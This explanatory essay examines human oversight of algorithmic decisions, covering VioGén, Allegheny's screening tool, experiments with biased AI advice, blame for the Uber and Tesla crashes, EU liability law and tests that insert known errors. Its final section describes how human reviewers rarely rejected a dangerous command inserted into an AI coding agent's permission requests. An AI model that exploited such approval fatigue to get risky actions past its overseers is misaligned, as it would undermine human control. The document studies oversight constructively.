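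Judges are supposed to provide a second check, but they may rely on the same score. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman at negligible risk after her husband punched and choked her. The next day, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a judgment against the Spanish state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

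Eticas found it unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives. Spanish law requires controls such as audits for fully automated public decisions, but VioGén falls outside that rule because an officer can change the score. Eticas argues that the law should also require independent audits of systems like VioGén. The EU court's reasoning in the SCHUFA case supports looking at what actually determines the decision. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

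### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* explains how Allegheny County's software produced its first scores for the hotline's call screeners. One model estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home, and another estimated how likely the child was to be reported again. The software converted each estimate into a number from 1 to 20, with 20 for the riskiest twentieth of cases, and showed the highest number for any child in the family.

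A screener could therefore easily misread a score of 20. It might mean only that a sibling of the child the caller was worried about was likely to be reported again, not that any child was certain to be removed.

If any child's risk score for removal was 18 or higher, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

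After the launch in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the correct values. For example, the calculation might omit a parent's earlier contact with child welfare services. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared screeners' decisions on calls with correct scores to their decisions on calls with incorrect scores.

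| What the screen showed | What the software should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All calls with the label, right or wrong | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No mandatory label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |

The screeners were best at noticing when a score was too low. They investigated calls that should have been labeled mandatory at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Their choices also seem to have been good. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

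Caseworkers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 57% of calls wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with about 45% of all calls in the study. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, so the remaining 43% is not the share of errors that caseworkers caught.

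After the software launched, the screeners investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before. They seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

#### Knowledge of the case without knowledge of the system

The screen showed neither an explanation of the score nor the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if they had seen the data, which implies that they did not detect it. Screeners still corrected for many of its effects.

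The screeners could do this because they had the caller's account and access to the county's records, which were still correct. If the software had counted a family's history as zero, a screener could open the file and see the earlier reports. A Spanish officer who had entered incomplete answers had no file like this to check. The screeners also had time to check and experience making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

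An explanation of each score could have helped the screeners notice the suspicious zeros, but it could also have led busy staff to think they no longer needed to open the records.

The study's favourable result applies only to scores that differed from what the software would have produced with the right data, which screeners could find in the records. The study did not test how well screeners catch errors the model makes when its data are correct, where the file might contain nothing that contradicts the score. If the records themselves had been wrong, screeners could have spotted the error only from the call.

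The study is also retrospective, so it could not vary the screeners' access to records, their time or their experience to find out which mattered most. But it describes real decisions about families, and no researcher could ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose.

#### Racial disparities with and without the screeners

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. After the county supplied corrected data, they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which covers calls that screeners were free to investigate or not.

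| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the screeners reduced the tool's racial disparity. This is true compared with full automation, which the county did not use, but the gap hardly changed from the screeners' own earlier decisions. The last two rows differ partly because the tool alone would have investigated more children in both groups, but its ratio of Black to white children was also higher, at 1.36 compared with 1.16.

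A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, and the findings on accuracy reversed when the data were corrected. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 51.0% accurate, compared with 46.5% for the screeners who used it. With the corrected data, the screeners were more accurate, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that the data show which is more accurate. They also point out that the screeners and the tool have different aims, so the tool's predictions are not a fair standard for judging the screeners.

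Risk scores can also reduce disparities in caseworkers' decisions. In a field experiment with child protection workers, *Better Together* (2025) found that access to a risk score reduced the disproportionate investigation of Black children whose scores were low. This may be because the score led workers to compare these children with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. For the score to have this effect, workers need to give it some weight even when it conflicts with their first impression.

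#### The tool today

Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the software as still in use. The studies of wrong scores and racial disparities concern the first version, which the county replaced in December 2018, so their findings may not apply to how screeners use the current version.

The county's own descriptions also show how easily someone could misunderstand the score. A page from Allegheny County (2019) says the tool predicts placement in foster care, while the current page says it estimates the likelihood of "harm within two years". These differ because a child can suffer harm without anyone finding out, and placement depends partly on the authorities' decisions. A screener who relied on the newer description might think a low score meant a child was safe, when it might mean only that the authorities were unlikely to remove the child.

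### Professionals who knew that an AI discriminated

The Allegheny screeners did well with little knowledge of their system. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested almost the opposite case, in which professionals knew about a system's flaw but had no extra information about the people they were judging.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to someone who had lent it to them. The researchers used the results to train AI models to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models used neither.

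Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw advice from a fair model and a third saw advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how much weight the model gave to each characteristic and how it had graded each applicant.

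The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model. They favoured men when they used the generic model, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. Accurate knowledge of the flaw therefore did not protect the applicants.

Money may explain part of this. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid, and most would have earned more by following either model. Someone who fully understood the discrimination could still choose to profit from it. In interviews with 13 participants, the researchers found that people saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers had epistemic access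 but may have lacked fitting intentions.

However, the professionals often did not follow the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Because they relied on the AI so little, it did not increase their earnings. They saw the same facts as the model, so they had no outside information with which to correct it. They could only weigh the facts differently, which left plenty of room for their own preferences.

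Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. There is some evidence for this, but it is limited. People who said they preferred men or Germans did choose them more often, and the fair model did not remove these preferences. However, the preferences had no more influence with either model than without AI.

The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real office. Participants told the interviewers that they could judge an applicant's particular situation and "soft" qualities better than an AI, but they never met the applicants, and only a few euros were at stake. In an interview, real recruiters might correct a bad recommendation or find more reasons to favour someone like themselves.

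### Advice that fits a stereotype

Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier work by public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. In that work, participants assessed teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so there was no sign of a special tendency to trust machines.

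In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. With this pattern, called selective adherence, a reviewer can look independent by rejecting some of the advice while leaving in place the errors that do most harm to minorities.

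It is less clear that officials behave this way. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They ran the test shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination by algorithms. If so, publicity about one failure may have changed how officials behaved, which a general warning often fails to do, though nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

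In *Just like I thought*, an experiment with a mock system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust. This selectivity could help when an officer's intuition comes from knowing the neighbourhood and the system is wrong, but it leads the officer to reject good advice when the intuition is a prejudice and the system is right.

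The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI system and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Allegheny study could provide some of this feedback, because social workers visited the families whom screeners chose to investigate. It could provide much less about the families nobody visited.

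## Who is blamed when the overseer fails

When an overseer misses an error, people can blame the overseer, the organisation that arranged the work, or the company that made the system. Experiments suggest that people judge a machine more leniently if a human was supposed to be watching it. Real cases show this less clearly. The best-known prosecution of an overseer involved a death that the person could probably have prevented. In a large verdict against Tesla, the jury still put most of the blame on the driver.

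### Elish's argument

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that automation can take control away from a person but leave them responsible. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main cases are older than current AI. In 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline.

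In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. All 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

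In both accidents, the operators misunderstood what the system was doing, partly because of what its instruments showed. US aviation rules add to the problem by making the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has not officially malfunctioned, so only the pilot can be blamed.

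Elish's evidence is two accidents and a selection of news reports about them. It shows that people blamed the operators, but not how often this happens or whether the blame lasts. The official investigations of both accidents also criticised design or training.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the New York Times attributed the overdoses to a computer mistake in a headline. The technicians could not have known about the fault unless patients reported pain. The accidents also became public almost two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

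### What would show that Elish is right

An overseer who gets blamed is not necessarily a moral crumple zone, because some overseers are simply careless. Elish's argument requires evidence of three things:

- The overseer had limited control over the outcome, and others had as much or more.
- The overseer received more blame than that degree of control justified.
- The makers or managers received less blame because an overseer was there.

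News coverage of an accident cannot show how the presence of an overseer affected people's reactions, because nobody knows how they would have reacted to the same accident without one. An experiment can compare the two cases.

### Blame shared between a driver and a car

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some of the cars had a human driver and a machine driver, one of which drove while the other had to monitor and intervene. Participants rated how much each was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. For the machine, the researchers averaged the ratings of the car and the company that made it.

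The table shows one study's results for stories in which the car was heading for a pedestrian and nobody stopped it. The ratings for humans are derived from the published regression results.

| Type of car | Rating for the machine and its maker | Rating for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives alone | 76 | n/a |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 60 | 70 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 49 | 73 |

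The machine made the same mistake in the first two rows, but its rating was 16 points lower when a human was supposed to be monitoring it. This supports the claim that an overseer's presence protects the maker.

People were not generally lenient towards machines. In other stories, where the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, participants blamed a machine about as much as a human for the same mistake. They also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so the leniency does not seem to come from a belief that the machine could not have done better.

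The experiment does not show that people blame overseers unfairly. The stories did not compare a human who had four seconds to react with one who had half a second, or one who understood the car with one who did not. The leniency also disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards the makers of cars with shared control, and that national safety rules may therefore be needed. That would be a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone to make such cars safe.

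### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Experiments with radiologists show how an AI's advice changes the blame for a mistake that the radiologist made. They do not test Elish's argument directly, because a radiologist who reviews AI output usually makes the final decision.

In a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, 1,334 adults acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient later died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

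| What the jurors were told | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, plus how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, plus its error rate | Lower than without the error rate |

Making the same mistake as the AI did little to protect radiologists from blame, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. They were blamed much more when they disagreed with the AI and it was right.

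The error rate matters because jurors know that the bleed was real, whereas the radiologist saw only a scan and a warning. If half of such warnings are false, a radiologist who dismisses one may have made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. But a juror who thinks the AI is almost always right will see the same decision as reckless. In the interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (AJMC, 2026), Bernstein suggests that people are prone to "magical thinking about AI" and that giving them error rates corrects it.

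This explanation is less convincing when the AI missed the bleed too. Jurors may instead have reasoned that if the AI's negative results are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed must have been unusually hard to see.

Overseers and the juries that judge them therefore both need to know a system's error rate. A nurse needs to know how many sepsis alerts are right to decide how to respond to one, and a jury needs the same figure to decide whether ignoring an alert was careless. If a hospital never obtains the figure, the overseer has to make decisions without it and may later have to defend them without that evidence.

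#### One reading or two

The same research group tested whether jurors' judgments depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found no brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly marked as abnormal. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI marked it. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

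The additional reading made the radiologist look more careful, but in both versions the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

Reading the images twice might help other patients, but the evidence is weak. In the Milan experiment, reading the images first made little difference to how often breast radiologists followed wrong advice. The experiment did not cover the error the jurors judged, which was rejecting correct advice. Still, a hospital could adopt two readings for legal protection without finding out whether its radiologists catch more errors. Bernstein told AJMC that the additional reading takes more time, which each practice has to weigh against the lower liability.

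Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, warns that the threat of liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then face additional tests and anxiety. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study described the same pressure, saying they felt compelled to follow up marks they doubted.

These experiments probably simplify what happens in court. The jurors read about a case instead of hearing experts questioned about it, and they judged only the radiologist, with no option to put part of the blame on the hospital or the software company.

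### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the car and take over if it failed.

#### What the safety driver had to do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found that Vasquez had to watch both the road and the driving system, with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet and take over in an emergency.

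She had three weeks of training, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummy pedestrians. She had also completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators ruled out a lack of knowledge of how the system operated as a factor in the crash.

The problem was Vasquez's attention, as she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where investigators say she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging program on a work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

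| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 1.2 seconds | The system calculates that a collision is imminent but holds back emergency braking |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
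| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer away |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system less well because it rarely fails. So knowing that a test car can fail is not enough to keep a person watching it.

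#### What the company had done

Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path.

When the system finally detected the emergency, it held off hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid sudden stops for false alarms and to let the driver take over. After that second, the car could no longer stop in time, and the design did not allow emergency braking just to reduce the impact.

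The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when driving the car because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber had also weakened its human safeguard about five months before the crash by reducing the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Half received more training and half lost their jobs. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching the road.

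After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. These changes suggest that Uber could have made its tests safer without ending them.

#### Who was prosecuted

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the system. It said the contributing factors were Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

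The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. Polk replied in a March 2019 letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further (Polk, 2019, as reported by Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona.

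The case fits only part of Elish's argument. Vasquez had a real opportunity to prevent the death, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. Uber had at least as much control over the risk, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges. This may be partly because it is easier to prosecute one careless person than to prosecute a company for a series of decisions about software and staffing.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Vasquez had causal power and epistemic access, and the dispute is about whether she had self-control. A dull job is a better excuse for letting one's mind wander than for watching a television show.

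### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

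In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the responsibility for the crash on McGee and 33% on Tesla (Marquette Law School, 2025). Tesla was told to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). About $43 million of that was its share of the compensation, and $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

#### The case against Tesla

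According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three additional features:

- a restriction that prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Their lead lawyer said the name "Autopilot" was evidence that Tesla was willing to mislead people (Michigan Public, 2025).

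Under this last argument, the maker helped cause the driver's misunderstanding. If a name leads people to think a car needs less watching than it does, a warning in the manual may not correct that impression. But the jury's percentages do not show how much the name influenced its decision compared with the missing features.

#### Tesla's defence

The Chamber, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla. It argues that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had therefore overridden the car's safety features, and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that drivers do not need a warning that looking for a phone is dangerous, and that makers may leave out new safety technology if they have to pay for such crashes.

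The point about the accelerator is serious, because a driver who overrides a system is no longer just supervising it. The point about other cars is weaker. Even if no competitor offered a feature, Tesla might have been able to provide it, especially on a car with a system that other cars may not have had.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal, she said the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. Electrek reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the judgment or reduce the punitive damages.

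Even if the verdict stands, Tesla may pay less. It says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is based on the compensation owed by all parties, which would leave the award unchanged.

#### What the verdict means for Elish's argument

If a strong version of Elish's argument were right, the careless driver, McGee, would have taken all the blame. Instead, the jury made Tesla pay a very large sum, although it assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla. The verdict also counts against the concern that juries will always be too lenient towards makers, but it is only one case.

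Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) explains that an earlier jury cleared Tesla in the first trial about a fatal Autopilot crash, which involved a driver who had been drinking. The victims in the Benavides case were bystanders who had not chosen to use Autopilot. Jurors may be more willing to blame a maker when denying compensation would leave an innocent person with the loss.

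Tempe and Key Largo also led to different kinds of legal proceedings. Because Uber settled, no jury had to divide responsibility for Herzberg's death between the company and Vasquez. The criminal case could not divide it either, because Vasquez was the only defendant.

### What European liability law changes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could move more of the cost of AI failures to the companies that make the systems. It explicitly covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

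An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's design duties apply, courts might presume on this ground that a system people cannot properly oversee is defective.

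The directive matters especially when the overseer also made a mistake. Suppose defective software hides a brain bleed, a radiologist carelessly approves the result, and the patient suffers €900,000 of damage. The manufacturer must pay the patient the full €900,000, even though the radiologist was also at fault. National law may then allow it to recover part of the money from the hospital or the radiologist. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury's division of responsibility left Tesla owing only a third of the compensation.

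The rule is different when the overseer is the injured person. A driver who is hurt while ignoring the road may receive less compensation, or none.

#### Harms and organisations outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover a wrongly refused benefit or a lost job, so it would be of little use to most people whom caseworkers misjudge. An error also does not prove a defect, because all diagnostic software misses some cases. A court has to decide whether the software was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

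The directive generally does not cover deployers unless they substantially modify the product. A patient who thinks a hospital gave its radiologists too little time or training usually has to rely on national negligence law. In many countries, employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital or its insurer may pay the compensation while the radiologist faces disciplinary proceedings.

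The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made some negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, such as when a deployer failed to follow the instructions or monitor the system, they could also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

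The withdrawal has a limited effect on human oversight because the proposal's preamble excluded harm caused by a person who had considered an AI system's advice and then acted on it. A patient whose radiologist followed a wrong suggestion would therefore probably have gained nothing from the proposal. The Commission reasoned that such harm was no harder to trace than any other human mistake. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on this reasoning because they show that an AI suggestion can change what the person decides.

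The AI Act does allow authorities to fine deployers, but a fine does not compensate the person who was harmed.

### When it makes sense to hold the overseer liable

Holding overseers liable can give them a reason to be careful. For example, a driver who could be prosecuted for watching television while driving has one more reason to watch the road.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm during a shift if the overseer is careless, and *q* the chance if the overseer is careful. Let *S* be the cost to the overseer of the sanction that follows such harm, and *k* the effort of being careful. The threat of the sanction makes care worthwhile if:

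(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *k*

Suppose that careful watching reduces the chance of a fatal crash from 1 in 10,000 shifts to 1 in 50,000, and that the driver regards the sanction as equivalent to losing $500,000. The threat of the sanction then gives the driver an incentive worth $40 per shift to watch carefully. That might persuade someone to leave a phone at home, but it is a weak incentive to watch an uneventful road for hours. A chime that sounds whenever the driver looks away may be more effective, because it does not depend on a rare disaster.

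If being careful makes no difference, even the harshest sanction achieves nothing. Operator liability therefore requires that the operator could have done better. Vasquez could have, but the Dutch civil servant who received fraud scores without reasons could do little to check them, and the Therac-25 technicians had no sign of the fault on their screens.

This condition also helps with an overseer who lacks knowledge because they skipped the training. Sterz and colleagues' definition excuses that person, but they could have done better earlier by attending, and a sanction for skipping the training would give others a reason to attend. An employer that offered no training cannot make this argument against its staff.

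Baird warns that even an overseer who could do better may respond to liability by choosing whichever decision is easier to defend. That choice lowers the overseer's risk of blame without necessarily reducing the risk of harm to patients.

Holding the overseer liable also does not have to reduce the company's liability. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on. The threat of a sanction could have given both Vasquez and Uber a reason to prevent the death, but the criminal case punished only Vasquez.

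## Proposals to test overseers and shift duties to institutions

Sanctions come only after an accident, so researchers and regulators have proposed testing in advance whether overseers catch errors and holding organisations responsible for the results. Some proposals depend on the overseer understanding the system, while others require only proof that the overseer's decisions are good enough.

### Inserting known errors into the work

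Airports already test baggage screeners in this way. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the projection; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system records every hit and miss, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

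Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport, which aimed to project an item onto 2.9% of bags. They also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to pass these tests, so the scores reflect skill at finding real threats. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projected ones, perhaps because some projections look artificial. A screener with a TIP score of 90% would therefore not necessarily find 90% of real weapons.

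A hospital or benefits office could adapt the procedure to AI:

1. Collect past cases whose correct answer it knows, for example from a biopsy.
2. Attach wrong outputs to some of them and correct outputs to others, and mix them into the ordinary queue.
3. Record the reviewer's final decision in each case.
4. Tell the reviewer straight away that it was a test, before anyone acts on the decision.

The cases with wrong outputs show how often overseers catch errors, and those with correct outputs show how often they wrongly override the system. An office would need both rates, but the airport data cover only the first because Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms.

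#### How many inserted errors are enough

Suppose an office wants to distinguish a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 60%, and sets the pass mark at 50%. The table shows how often chance would produce the wrong result, assuming all the inserted errors are equally hard to catch.

| Inserted errors | Chance that the 40% reviewer passes (or that the 60% reviewer fails) |
|---|---|
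| 11 | 25% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 65 | 5% |
| 131 | 1% |

About 65 errors is a reasonable minimum for judging one person. If errors made up 2.9% of the workload, a reviewer would have to handle about 2,240 cases to see 65. A content moderator who reviews 1,600 posts a day would reach that number in two days, while a caseworker with 20 cases a day would need more than five months.

An office with few cases could pool the results of all its reviewers to measure how well its oversight works overall, but not how well each reviewer does. It could also test whether giving reviewers better information about the system helps them catch errors. It would need about 100 inserted errors for reviewers with the information and another 100 for reviewers without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%.

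Smaller differences take longer to detect. At the airport, about 100 projections per screener were usually enough for a rough comparison. Meeting the highest standard recommended for scores that affect someone's job took 357 to 728 projections, depending on the period, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

The false override rate is harder to measure when the system is accurate. If a system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 45% of its errors, their review lowers total errors when they wrongly override 2% of correct outputs, but raises them when they wrongly override 3%. Distinguishing 2% from 3% with the same 5% risk of a wrong result takes about 2,600 correct outputs. An office can therefore learn fairly quickly that its reviewers miss most errors, but it needs much longer to learn whether their review reduces total errors.

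#### Errors that nobody thought to insert

An organisation can insert only the errors it has thought of. A test designer could easily have overlooked the zeros that a database fault fed into Allegheny County's risk scores, for example. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases. And because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, frequent test errors may make reviewers more alert. Airports use TIP partly for this reason, but the measured catch rate may therefore hold only while the tests continue.

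Test results could make blame fairer. If most trained reviewers miss a certain kind of error in tests, an employer cannot reasonably blame one of them for missing it in a real case. But an employer could misuse the results by disciplining reviewers for low scores caused by their workload or the screen design.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

The AI company Anthropic has tested people who supervise Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software, by inserting an error. The agent used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

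According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless, just as rarely changing a profile did not prove that the Polish clerks were.

Inserted errors give better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

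Each person in the study was given only one inserted error, so the results cannot be used to tell good reviewers from bad ones, but they do measure the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product that includes the automated check. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe commands the testers and the automated check would have blocked.

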